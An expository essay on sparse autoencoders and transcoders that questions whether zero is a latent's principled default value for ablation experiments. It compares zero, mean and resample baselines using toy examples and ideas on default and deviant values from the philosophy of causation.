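# Zero as the default state of sparse autoencoder and transcoder latents

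## Sparse dictionaries, ablation baselines and default values

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal values of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. The SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Each direction has a corresponding unit, called a latent, whose value sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. On most tokens, most latents are exactly zero. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of one part of the network instead of reconstructing an activation. The term "sparse dictionary" covers both.

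Researchers build these dictionaries because a network's own units are hard to interpret. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, which processes every token separately), and a single neuron in it tends to respond to many unrelated things. Latents often respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. In *Position*, a defense of SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer the intuition that a whole dataset may span many concepts but one sentence contains only a few, so forcing most latents to be zero gives some reason to expect each one to represent a single concept. They define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of one concept.

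Under that definition, a zero means that the concept is absent. This interpretation is less obviously justified than it seems, and so is the common practice of setting a latent to zero to find out what it does. Much of the literature calls both the latent and the concept a "feature", which makes the problem easy to miss. With separate terms, one can ask whether the latent is zero exactly when the concept is absent.

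### The equations

Let x be the activation on one token. The SAE computes its latents f(x), and from them a reconstruction x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per latent. The dot product of that row with x, plus the latent's own bias, gives a score (the pre-activation) for how well x matches what the latent responds to. The function σ then turns the scores into the latents' activations, which are never negative. On the decoder side, column i of W_dec is the latent's decoder direction d_i, so the second equation says

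x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b_dec.

When every latent is zero, the decoder outputs only its bias, b_dec. Some versions also subtract a constant vector from x before encoding it, but this doesn't affect the discussion below.

Reconstructions are imperfect, and the usual way to handle this is to give the shortfall a name. The error ε(x) is whatever the reconstruction misses, so that

x = x̂ + ε(x)

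holds exactly for every activation, however good or bad the dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many latents as the activation has coordinates, and treated both the latents and the error as parts of the model's own computation. This is a bookkeeping move, and a legitimate one, since the sum on the right is the same vector as the x on the left. It does not show that the network uses the terms of the sum separately.

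The training loss is commonly the squared length of the error plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations (an L1 penalty). A larger λ produces more zeros but a worse reconstruction.

A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE but has a different target. Its input x is the input of an MLP, and its output should match the MLP's output, MLP(x). As with an SAE, the target equals the transcoder's output plus an error. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and stress in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAEs and transcoders differ only in this training objective. However, an SAE latent describes something in an existing activation, while a transcoder latent describes part of the step from one activation to the next. Its encoder row is in the space of the MLP's input, and its decoder direction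 is in the space of the MLP's output.

### Where the exact zeros come from

Everything so far would also work if σ left a small nonzero value on every latent. Three common choices of σ produce exact zeros, each in a different way.

ReLU leaves positive scores unchanged and sets all others to zero, so scores just below zero and far below zero both become 0. The L1 penalty also pushes weak positive activations towards zero. JumpReLU replaces the cutoff at zero with a learned threshold for each latent. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 can therefore be 0 or greater than 1, but never 0.3.

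TopK compares the scores of all latents on the token, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The TopK formula in Peng and colleagues then applies a ReLU, so a negative score becomes zero even if it ranks among the top k. No L1 penalty is necessary, since k directly caps the number of active latents. A latent's value under TopK depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own, whereas under ReLU or JumpReLU it depends only on its own score and threshold.

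Researchers measure sparsity in two ways. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually reported as a mean over a dataset. The dictionaries that Dunefsky and colleagues compare have mean L0 values from the tens to the low hundreds. Density is the fraction of tokens on which a given latent is active. The densities of all latents sum to the mean L0, so a dictionary with 30,000 latents and a mean L0 of 60 has an average density of 0.2%, although the densities of individual latents can vary widely.

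A toy dictionary makes this concrete. Take activations with two coordinates and three latents, whose decoder directions are

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1), d_3 = (−0.6, 0.8).

In this example, the encoder rows are the same three vectors, each encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is (0.2, 0.1). For the activation x = (3, 1), the three scores are 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5. ReLU turns them into f = (2.5, 0.5, 0), so L0 is 2. The reconstruction is 2.5 d_1 + 0.5 d_2 + b_dec = (2.7, 0.6), and the error is (0.3, 0.4). JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1, or TopK with k = 1, would also set latent 2 to zero.

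Take a second token with activation (2.5, 2), where the scores are 2, 1.5 and −0.4. Latent 2 has a value of 1.5 under JumpReLU but is still zero under TopK with k = 1, because latent 1 scored higher. Over these two tokens, latent 2 has a density of 1 under ReLU, 0.5 under JumpReLU and 0 under TopK, with the same encoder and activations.

### Removing a latent means putting something in its place

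To measure what latent 1 contributed to the model's next-word prediction on the first token, where its value was 2.5, an experimenter has to run the model again with latent 1 set to some other value and compare the two outputs. The result depends on which value the experimenter picks.

Marks and colleagues define this as an indirect effect. Let m be a number computed from the model's output. A unit's effect is m when the experimenter sets the unit to its contrast value, the value it takes on a contrasting input, minus m when the model runs undisturbed. In their example, the input is "The teacher", the contrasting input is "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A large effect then shows only that the unit matters for whether the model continues with a singular or a plural verb.

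Experimenters do not always have a pair of inputs that differ in just one respect. Without one, they replace the unit's value with something more generic, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the value to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the unit's value on another input, drawn at random, and experimenters usually average the effect over many draws. If everything downstream were linear, this averaged effect would equal the effect of mean ablation, provided both use the same reference set. Language models are not linear, so the two effects can differ.

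For a latent there is a simple formula that covers all of these. Compute the error once, on the undisturbed activation, and keep it fixed. Then replace f_i by a baseline value c. Every other term in the decomposition of x stays where it was, and the edited activation is

x − (f_i − c) d_i.

Zero-ablating latent i (c = 0) while keeping the reconstruction error changes the activation from x to x − f_i d_i, which removes only that latent's contribution. For a transcoder, the same subtraction applies to the MLP's output. The later layers then run on the edited vector, and any change in the prediction comes from removing f_i d_i.

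In the toy dictionary with ReLU, assume latent 1 averages 0.4 over a reference set and the resampling draws the second token.

| Ablation of latent 1 on x = (3, 1) | Value in place of 2.5 | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (0.5, 1) |
| Mean | 0.4 | (0.9, 1) |
| Resample | 2 | (2.5, 1) |

If the rest of the model only read off the first coordinate, latent 1 would have an effect of size 2.5, 2.1 or 0.5. All three values are correct. Keeping the error also matters. If an experimenter drops it and feeds the model only the reconstruction without latent 1, the later layers receive (0.2, 0.6). The change in the prediction then combines the effect of removing the latent with the effect of removing everything the dictionary failed to capture.

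Researchers switch between baselines, sometimes within one study. Marks and colleagues use a latent's value on the paired input as the baseline when they have pairs, and zero when they have only single inputs. In one single-input case, they studied a classifier that had learned to predict a person's profession from gendered cues. They scored latents by the estimated effect of setting them to zero, then ablated those that a human judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on profession, measured on balanced data, rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

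When they test a circuit (a subset of units that they propose as the explanation of some behaviour), they switch to mean ablation for everything outside it, with a separate mean for each position in the sentence. The circuit's score is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where C is the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every unit at its mean. They interpret m(∅) as how well the model does when it has information about the task but none about the particular input. The baseline sits in both halves of the fraction, so it fixes what counts as explaining nothing. Dunefsky and colleagues use a whole-layer version as a floor in the same spirit: they replace an MLP's output with its average over the dataset, and a transcoder has to do better than that to be worth anything.

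### Default and deviant values

One of these baselines may be the right one, or the choice may be a matter of taste. Philosophers of causation have worked on a similar question. Calling something a cause often means that things would have gone differently without it, and we have to specify what "without it" means.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, distinguishes between default and deviant values of a variable. The default value is the one we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes, and any other value is deviant. The definition is based on the idea that some states persist until something disturbs them, while others need a cause to bring them about. Which states persist on their own depends on the theory, and the answer can change with the level of analysis. In everyday biology, a person stays alive unless something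 kills her, so being alive is the default. A physiologist, who sees how much work a body does to stay alive, might treat death as the default.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build defaults into a formal theory of causation. In one of their examples, a homeowner is on holiday during hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. They would have survived if the weather had been cooler or the neighbour had watered them, yet several philosophers hold that the weather killed them and the neighbour did not. In the formal theory, a what-if scenario counts only when it is at least as normal as what actually happened. If the default is not to water other people's flowers, the scenario in which the neighbour waters them is less normal than the actual one, so her inaction does not count as a cause. If the neighbour had promised to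 water them, the default would change and her inaction would count as a cause, even though the flowers would depend on water exactly as before.

Halpern and Hitchcock also distinguish several ideas that people often conflate under the word "normal". A default is what one assumes without further information. A statistical norm is the most frequent or average value. A norm can also be a rule, or a standard of proper functioning, such as how a car engine should run. Mean ablation replaces a unit's value with an average, which is at best a statistical norm and need not be a value the unit would keep if nothing acted on it.

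Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, shows why a theory of causation might need default values, using two stories with the same equations but different verdicts. In one, a British agent supplies poison for a president's food. An American agent sees this and abandons a plan to use explosives, and the president dies of the poison. In the other, a tornado approaches a farm, Aunt Em runs to the storm cellar, the tornado flattens the house, and she survives. In both stories, an initial event switches on one route to the outcome and switches off another that would also have led there. The British agent's act caused the death, but hardly anyone would say that the tornado caused Aunt Em to survive. Gallow attributes this to a difference between the switched-off routes, since an agent who does nothing is in a default state and a house in ruins is not. Others have drawn similar distinctions,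 including Ned Hall, whose 2007 account Gallow discusses alongside Hitchcock's.

Gallow makes two refinements that matter for units with many values. First, defaults come in degrees. A chef standing idle is in a more default state than one cooking an ordinary meal, who is in a more default state than one cooking a poisoned meal. Second, a variable may have no default value. A switch that sends current down the left or right wire stays where someone leaves it, and neither position is more default than the other. Philosophers dispute whether causation needs defaults at all, and *Cause without Default* (Blanchard and Schaffer, 2017) is the standard reference for the view that it does not.

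The picture that comes closest to a latent is the neuron diagram, which philosophers use to draw simple causal systems. Its "neurons" are idealised units that fire or stay silent:

```
A ──▶ E ●── B
```

The arrow means that A stimulates E, and the dot means that B blocks E. E fires if A fires and B does not. By convention, every unit is off unless another unit stimulates it. Hitchcock turns this convention into the principle that a variable is at its default when all the variables that feed into it are at theirs. Here, if A and B are both off, E is off too.

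Now suppose that A fires, B stays silent, and E fires. E's firing depends on both, since E would have been silent if A had been silent or if B had fired. A's departure from its default satisfactorily explains, by itself, why E departed from its own. B stayed at its default, and its silence matters only because A was firing. Hitchcock calls E's dependence on B parasitic and leaves open whether it is causation.

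Hitchcock usually writes 0 for a default value and 1 for a deviant one, but this is only a labelling convention. Silence is E's default because E stays silent when nothing stimulates it, whatever number labels that state. A latent's zero is a number that an encoder outputs, and calling it a default requires a further argument. That argument starts from how closely a latent resembles a unit in such a diagram, since a latent stays at zero until its input pushes it past a threshold.

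## The argument for zero as a latent's default

The argument for treating zero as a latent's default, as silence is for a unit in a neuron diagram, has four premises:

1. A latent is zero on most inputs.
2. Its positive values mark the presence of one concept.
3. The usual value of a variable, at which the thing it marks is absent, is the variable's default.
4. To find out what a variable contributes, one should compare its actual value with its default.

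The conclusion is that zero is the principled baseline for a latent, so an experimenter who wants to remove a latent should set it to zero. Premise 4 is easy to leave unstated, but the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about ablation. If the argument works, latents also have an advantage over the network's own neurons, because a neuron that responds to many unrelated things has no single concept whose absence a particular value could mark.

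### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is a claim about frequency, so we can check it by counting. A latent that is active on more than half of all tokens is a counterexample. But the count depends on the text. With the same network and dictionary, a latent for Arabic is inactive on nearly every token of an English corpus and active on most tokens of an Arabic newspaper. *Graded Causation and Defaults* mentions work by Sytsma and colleagues on whether causal judgments depend on what is typical for an individual or for the population the individual belongs to. Someone who studies a latent on a single prompt must similarly choose between what is typical of the web and what is typical of that document.

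Premise 2 claims that the concept is present whenever the latent is positive and absent whenever it is zero. The argument needs both claims, because premise 3 is about a value at which the concept is absent. The usual way of interpreting latents mostly tests the claim about positive values. As Peng and colleagues describe it, a researcher gives a language model some texts on which the latent is high and some on which it is low, and asks what the texts with high values have in common. The researcher can then have a language model label a sample of texts for that concept and measure how well the labels agree with the latent.

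For a rare concept, good agreement on a random sample is weak evidence that a latent's zeros indicate the concept's absence. Suppose a concept is present on 2% of tokens, and a latent fires on half of those and nowhere else. The latent is right on 99% of tokens, and when it is zero, the concept is absent about 99% of the time. But a latent that never fired would still be right on 98% of tokens. A better measure is how often the latent is zero when the concept is present, which is half the time in this example.

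Some indirect evidence suggests that latents are often inexact. Peng and colleagues review a 2025 evaluation by Wu and colleagues, who generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts and compared ways of detecting them. Four baselines, including logistic regression on the model's activations, did better than the SAE. If each concept had a latent that was on exactly when the concept was present, no method could have done better than using that latent. However, the dictionary might have no latent for some of the concepts, so the result is stronger evidence against every concept having a latent than against premise 2 for the latents that do have a clear concept.

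The word "one" in premise 2 is also open to doubt. Some concepts have many values, and a network may arrange these along a curve instead of a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such curves and surfaces for days, ages, temperatures and colours in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the curve seems to affect what the model does.

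In a hypothetical example, the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), and a latent equals the first coordinate when that is positive and zero otherwise. The latent is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and zero on the other four days. Its zero on Thursday only narrows down which day it is, and doesn't mean that the concept "day of the week" is absent.

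The latent's real concept may well be "a day close to Monday", which is absent on Thursday. But if we can always redefine the concept as whatever the latent fires on, premise 2 is true by definition. Peng and colleagues avoid this by tying concepts to descriptions in natural language, which gives the premise some content. However, a latent can then fail the test because nobody has a good description for what it tracks.

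How a dictionary divides up a curve depends partly on the researcher's settings. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations from known curves and surfaces, and trained SAEs with 512 latents on them. When about four latents could be active at once, a small group of latents spanned each shape. With many more active, individual latents became less specific. In real models they found some latents specialised for a small region and others shared across the whole shape. So a zero on one latent could rule out a particular region of a curve, while a zero on another could be much less specific.

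Premise 3 fails if a variable's usual value is not its default, which can easily happen. A refrigerator is at 4°C nearly all the time, but it warms to room temperature if someone unplugs it. Measuring what its motor contributes therefore requires comparing 4°C with room temperature. Comparing 4°C with the usual temperature, which is also 4°C, would imply that the motor contributes nothing.

Premise 4 can fail even when everyone agrees on the default. Gallow suggests that we can recognise default values by what we imagine when we suppose that something did not happen. If we suppose that the chef did not poison the president's food, we imagine him cooking an ordinary meal, not shooting the president. We don't imagine him standing idle either, although idleness is his most default state. Comparing the poisoned meal with an idle chef would mix up the effects of the poison with the effects of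 being fed. Similarly, if a latent is at 8 on one token but at 5 on similar tokens, an experimenter who wants to explain the difference should use 5 as the baseline, even if zero is the default.

### Three senses of "default"

The refrigerator has a default temperature in three senses. The statistical default is its most common temperature, 4°C. The inertial default is the temperature it would have if nothing acted on it, which is room temperature. The stipulated default is the temperature someone set on the thermostat. The statistical and stipulated defaults are equal because the thermostat works, and their agreement is no evidence about the inertial default.

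Something similar is true of latents. An L1 penalty is lowest when a latent is zero, and TopK sets most latents to zero. In both cases, someone decided that zero should be the normal value, and training then made it common. Premise 1 is therefore true in the statistical sense largely because of that decision.

A latent's inertial default is harder to identify. Hitchcock defines defaults in terms of states that sustain themselves, but a latent has no earlier state to keep, because the encoder computes its value from scratch on every token. Hitchcock's physical examples also show that a default need not be zero. In Aristotle's physics, a body's default velocity is zero, because it stops unless something keeps it moving. In Newton's, the default is whatever velocity the body already had.

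The closest substitute is Hitchcock's principle that a variable is at its default when everything that feeds into it is at its default. A latent's default is then whatever the encoder outputs when the activation x is at its own default. In the toy dictionary above, every encoder bias was −0.5. If the default activation is (0, 0), every score is −0.5 and every latent is zero, as the argument requires. With a bias of +0.5, every latent would be on. Moreover, a working language model does not fall back to an all-zero activation when left alone. If the default is instead the average activation, and that average is (2, 0.3), then latent 1 has a score of 1.5 with the original bias of −0.5 and is on. The principle only moves the question from the latent to the activation, whose coordinates have no obvious default either.

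Zero does look inertial in a weaker sense, because a latent at zero tends to stay there when its input changes a little. On the activation (3, 1), latent 3 in the toy dictionary had a score of −1.5. Moving the activation to (2.5, 1.5) raises this score to −0.8, and latent 3 stays at zero. The same move lowers latent 1 from 2.5 to 2. This stability comes from the encoder's cutoff, though it makes the comparison with a neuron diagram tempting. The network's later layers receive the changed activation whether or not any latent changes.

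The argument goes wrong at premise 3, which calls the usual value the default and so switches from the statistical sense of "default" to the inertial one. Premise 1 uses the statistical sense, since it is about what happens on most inputs. Premise 4 is plausible in the inertial sense, because removing a cause should mean letting the variable take the value it would have without that cause. Halpern and Hitchcock point out in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that such shifts come naturally. Their example is that schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, because most people write with the right hand and so writing with the left seemed wrong.

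A defender could try to fix the argument by keeping to one sense throughout:

- With the statistical sense, the argument is valid, but premise 4 becomes a recommendation to compare a latent with its most common value. This is a reasonable thing to do if the question is how a token differs from a typical one. It is not the only reasonable thing, since the mean is also a statistical norm.
- With the stipulated sense, zero is a convention of the method. Researchers can adopt it, as long as they don't treat it as a discovery about the network.
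- With the inertial sense, premise 1 no longer helps, because how often a value occurs doesn't settle what a variable does when left alone.

The choice of default doesn't change the result of a zero ablation. On Halpern and Hitchcock's view, the equations of a causal model determine what would happen under each intervention, and defaults only affect which of these counterfactuals count when we say what caused what. So if a model's output changes by 2.5 when an experimenter sets a latent to zero, that result holds whichever value is the default, but calling 2.5 "the latent's contribution" requires a default.

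Some philosophers doubt that defaults can do even this much. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that adding a ranking of normal and abnormal states to a causal model makes some of its verdicts unclear, and leads it to predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgments are firm. If he is right, premise 4 has a problem that no fact about latents could solve. Halpern and Hitchcock are more optimistic. They admit that defaults depend partly on context, but think people can give reasons for and against them, as lawyers must when they argue over who caused some harm. One reason to be suspicious of zero in particular is that one can easily swap it for another value.

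### Swapping on and off

It is sometimes unclear which of two states is the absence of the other. Halpern and Hitchcock ask about an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. Holding her breath might be something she does or just the absence of breathing. The same problem arises for a latent, in a form simple enough to calculate.

As an illustration, take a latent f whose values always lie between 0 and some maximum c. Let d be its decoder direction and b the decoder bias. Ignoring the other latents, the decoder outputs f d + b. Now define a new latent

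g = c − f,

give it the direction −d, and change the bias to b + c d. The new output is

g(−d) + (b + c d) = −(c − f) d + b + c d = f d + b.

Replacing f with g leaves the reconstruction and its error unchanged on every token. But g is zero exactly when f is at its maximum, and vice versa. If f is on for French text and off otherwise, then g is on for everything except French. The decoder bias now includes f's maximum contribution for French, which g cancels on every non-French token.

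The sparsity penalty, rather than reconstruction, therefore determines which state is "off". Let f equal 8 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, with c = 8. Counting only this latent, the expected L0 is 0.01 for f and 0.99 for g. The expected L1 is 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 for f and 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 for g. Both versions fit the data equally well, so f has a much lower loss.

This advantage depends entirely on how common the concept is. If f equals 8 on a fraction p of tokens, the expected L1 is 8p for f and 8(1 − p) for g. The two are equal at p = 0.5, and above that g has the lower penalty. A penalty like this makes the rarer of the two states "on", whether or not that state is the presence of something.

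The 50% threshold is exact only for latents with two values. A latent f that is 0 on 40% of tokens, 2 on 59% and 8 on 1% has a density of 60%, but swapping it for g = 8 − f would raise the density to 99%, because g is zero only where f is 8. The expected L1 would rise from 1.26 to 6.74.

The choice between f and g matters for ablation. In the two-valued example with density 1%, the ablations change the activation as follows:

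| | Concept absent (99% of tokens) | Concept present (1% of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of f | 0 | 8 |
| Value of g | 8 | 0 |
| Zero ablation of f | no change | subtracts 8d |
| Zero ablation of g | adds 8d | no change |
| Mean ablation of f or g | adds 0.08d | subtracts 7.92d |

Zero-ablating g inserts the concept into every token that lacks it, rather than removing it. Mean ablation gives the same result for f and g, because the mean of g is 8 minus the mean of f. Setting a latent to its most common value also gives the same result for both, since f is usually 0 and g is usually 8, and these are the same state. So f = 0 can still be defended as the default on statistical grounds, but not merely because the value is the number zero.

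One limit of this example is that f must have a maximum. ReLU has no upper limit, so f might exceed c on some token, which would make g negative, and a latent cannot be negative. A researcher could set c to the largest value of f in a dataset, which makes the swap exact on that dataset, but it would fail on any new token where f is higher.

The other is that the encoder must be able to compute g. Let s be the score from which the encoder computes f = ReLU(s). In general, one ReLU unit cannot compute g from s. The exceptions are cases in which s is never negative, so f equals s. Reversing the score and adding c gives ReLU(c − s), which equals g when s is between 0 and c but is too large when s is negative, because ReLU has no upper limit. With c = 8 and s = −5, for example, f is 0 and g should be 8, but the unit outputs 13. Two units are enough if s is at most c, since ReLU(c − s) − ReLU(−s)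 then equals g.

The encoder maps many different scores to zero but keeps positive scores distinct. This supports the case for zero as the default, because it makes "on" and "off" more than labels in the encoder, but it doesn't settle whether the network itself has a matching asymmetry.

### The mode and the mean

For the latent that is 8 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, the mode and median are both 0, while the mean is 0.08. If it is a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2, mean ablation sets it to 0.08, a value that no input could produce.

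One argument for using the mean to summarise the latent's behaviour is that it is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from the latent's values. The difference here is very small, though, at 0.634 for the mean and 0.64 for zero. The median, which is zero here, has the smallest average absolute distance, at 0.08, about half the mean's 0.158.

When a rare latent is on, the choice hardly matters, since zero ablation subtracts 8d and mean ablation subtracts 7.92d. The small differences can add up when an experimenter ablates many latents together. If 1,000 latents like this one are all off on some token, zero ablation changes nothing, but mean ablation adds 0.08 of each direction. The sum is a vector of length about 2.5 if the directions are at right angles, and longer if they tend to point the same way. Experiments would have to measure how much this changes a real model's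 predictions.

The statistical case for zero is weaker for latents that are active more often. If a latent is 8 on 60% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mode and median are both 8, and its mean is 4.8. If a latent's positive values vary continuously, zero can be its mode even when it is active on most tokens. For example, it might be zero on 30% of tokens and have a different positive value on each of the others. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that a latent is zero on most inputs.

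### Sparse coding and a lump of probability at zero

Another argument for zero starts from a model of how activations arise. Sparse coding assumes that each data point is a sum of a few hidden factors out of many possible ones. Bhalla and colleagues trace this idea to papers by Olshausen and Field from 1996 and 1997, and treat SAEs as a way to work backwards from an activation to the factors that produced it. In the simplest version, each concept is a ray from the origin in a fixed direction, and a coefficient sets how far along the ray to go. The model assumes that a coefficient of zero means the concept is absent, since in both cases the concept adds nothing to the sum.

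The equivalence between a zero coordinate and an absent concept depends on the concept being represented by a ray. Bhalla and colleagues also consider a more general model, in which each concept that is present contributes a point on a curve or surface. If the days of the week form a circle around the origin, a text about Thursday adds a point on the circle, and a text about no day adds nothing. The circle doesn't pass through the origin, so absence differs from every day. But a single coordinate can be zero both for a particular day and for no day, and a latent that depends only on that coordinate has the same value in both cases.

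Even for a ray, there is a question about what the model assumes before seeing an activation. A spike-and-slab prior separates whether a concept is present from how strong it is. It gives the coefficient f the distribution

p(f) = (1 − π) δ₀(f) + π q(f).

π is the probability that the concept is present. The spike δ₀ puts all its probability at exactly zero, and the slab q spreads its probability over positive values. Setting π = 0.01 means assuming that f is exactly zero on 99% of tokens because the concept is absent from them. Reading zero as the concept's absence fits the argument better than any other reading.

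The L1 penalty corresponds to a different prior, the exponential p(f) = α e^(−αf). If the noise is Gaussian, minimising squared error plus an L1 penalty on nonnegative coefficients gives the most probable coefficients under this prior. The prior favours small values, but a coefficient has zero probability of being exactly zero, so under this model every concept is present on every token, mostly to a tiny degree.

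The exact zeros come from the estimation. Consider one latent on its own, with a direction of length 1, and let s be how far the activation extends along that direction. The value of f that minimises (s − f)² + λf, with f not allowed below zero, is

f = max(0, s − λ/2).

With λ = 1, an s of 8 gives f = 7.5, and an s of 0.3 gives f = 0. The second token might contain a weak trace of the concept, but including it would increase the penalty more than it reduces the error. A zero in this model means the concept is too weak to include.

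Under a spike-and-slab prior, a zero estimate would at least be a judgment that the concept is absent, although not a certain one. Suppose f is always 8 when the concept is present, and everything else in the activation adds noise to s with a standard deviation of 2. With π = 0.01, the concept is more likely present than absent only when s is above about 6.3. At s = 6, zero is still the best guess, even though there is a 36% chance that the concept is present. With π = 0.5, the cutoff would be 4, and the same activation would clearly indicate the concept. So a zero of this kind depends on both the activation and how rare the concept is elsewhere.

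An SAE's encoder applies one matrix, one bias and one cutoff instead of carrying out this calculation, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish its output from that of an ideal sparse decoder. The histogram of a latent's values still often looks like a spike and a slab, with a tall bar at zero and a spread of positive values, but a ReLU produces this shape from almost any distribution of scores. For example, if a score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding a bias of −2.33 and applying a ReLU gives exactly zero on 99% of tokens. The original score has no separate cluster of values and no break at 2.33. To find out whether a concept has an "off" state, researchers have to look at the network's activations and how the network uses them, since the latent would have zeros either way.

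## Zero and mean baselines for latents and for neurons

Experimenters have to choose a baseline whether or not latents have a default state. Marks and colleagues switch between zero, the latent's value on a paired input, and its mean. This choice partly determines which latents can have an effect.

This is easiest to see in how they score latents. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients. In the simplest version, the effect of moving latent i from its actual value f_i to a baseline c is

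effect ≈ (c − f_i) × (change in m per unit of f_i),

where m is again the number computed from the model's output. In their main experiments they average the gradient over ten points between the two values, which is more accurate in the earliest layers.

An inactive latent always has zero effect under a zero baseline, because c and f_i are equal, but it can have a large effect when the baseline comes from a paired input. Suppose a latent for plural nouns is 0 on "The teacher" and 5 on "The teachers". On "The teacher", the latent has no effect on the model's prediction of "is" under the zero baseline. The paired baseline sets the latent to 5, which pushes the model towards "are", so the latent's inactivity becomes part of the explanation, much like B's inactivity in the neuron diagram above.

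### Total contribution and variation within a task

Mean ablation treats constant latents differently. Suppose a model has to continue French sentences with the right verb form, and half the sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one. One latent tracks French text and is 6 on every sentence. Another tracks plural subjects and is 4 on plural sentences and 0 on singular ones. Each unit of the French latent raises m, the log-probability of the correct verb form, by 0.5. Each unit of the plural latent raises m by 1 on plural sentences and lowers it by 1 on singular ones.

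| Change in m | Singular sentence | Plural sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| French latent, zero ablation | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| French latent, mean ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural latent, zero ablation | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Plural latent, mean ablation | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Mean-ablating the French latent has no effect because its activation doesn't vary within the task. This is a good reason to use the mean when looking for circuits, since a circuit for verb agreement can then leave out every latent that is equally active on all the prompts, such as those for the language or the format. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to include everything the model needs to produce French.

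For the plural latent, the two baselines give the same average but have different effects. Setting it to 0 makes every sentence look singular, which is correct half of the time, while setting it to 2 removes the information about number from every sentence. The fact that a latent is inactive can carry information, and zero ablation leaves that information in place.

There is a general formula behind the table. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, split the estimated effect of a zero ablation into two terms. Let z be the latent's value at some position and g the change in m per unit of z. Averaged over prompts, the effect of setting z to zero is approximately

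−E[z g] = −E[z] E[g] − cov(z, g).

The first term is the latent's average level times the model's average sensitivity to it. The covariance measures whether the latent tends to be high on the prompts where it matters more. Replacing z with a fixed reference value r instead of zero changes the first term to (r − E[z]) E[g] and leaves the covariance as it was. If r is the latent's mean at that position, the first term vanishes:

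E[(E[z] − z) g] = −cov(z, g).

So zero ablation measures everything the latent adds, while mean ablation measures only what its variation adds. The French latent has no covariance term, and the plural latent's average sensitivity is zero, so its two averages agree. Both terms matter in real models. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, described below, the covariance term was larger for 17% to 52% of the latents, depending on the model.

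Neither baseline is right in general. When Marks and colleagues removed gender-related latents from a classifier, they wanted those latents to stop contributing, so zero was the natural choice. If their data had contained only women, mean ablation would have left a latent for female pronouns active. The mean also depends on the reference set. If half of the sentences in the verb task were English, with the French latent at 0, the latent's mean would drop to 3. Mean ablation would then lower its activation on the French sentences and raise it on the English ones.

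### Positions where a latent is silent

An experimenter who uses means must also decide which tokens to average over. For example, in a set of ten-token prompts, a latent for country names might be 8 on the third token and 0 on the rest. Zero ablation subtracts 8d at the third token, where d is the latent's decoder direction, and changes nothing else. The latent's mean over all tokens is 0.8, so ablating to that mean subtracts 7.2d at the third token and adds 0.8d at each of the other nine. With a separate mean for each position, the latent is already at its mean everywhere, so the ablation does nothing.

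Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital and adding two numbers. Their zero ablation sets one latent to zero at every token after the first, and their mean ablation sets it to its average over the task. Both keep the reconstruction error. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

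They ask whether the effect of an ablation can be predicted just by observing the model. Their main predictor is a linear probe, which fits a line relating the outcome to how far the activation at the prompt's last token extends along the latent's decoder direction. To predict an ablation's effect, they multiply the slope of this line by the average change the ablation makes at the last token.

If a latent never fires at the last token, zero-ablating it changes nothing there, and the probe predicts no effect. But the latent may have fired earlier in the prompt, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The table shows how often the probe predicted no effect, or almost none, when the gradient indicated one. The candidates are latents that a statistical method picked as relevant to a task, and a latent counts once for each task it was picked for.

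| Model | Latent–task pairs under zero ablation | Effect missed under zero ablation | Of these, latent never fires at the last token | Effect missed under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 37.0% | 15 of 17 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 29.6% | 67 of 68 | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 28.7% | 130 of 131 | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 4.3% | 1 of 1 | 0% |

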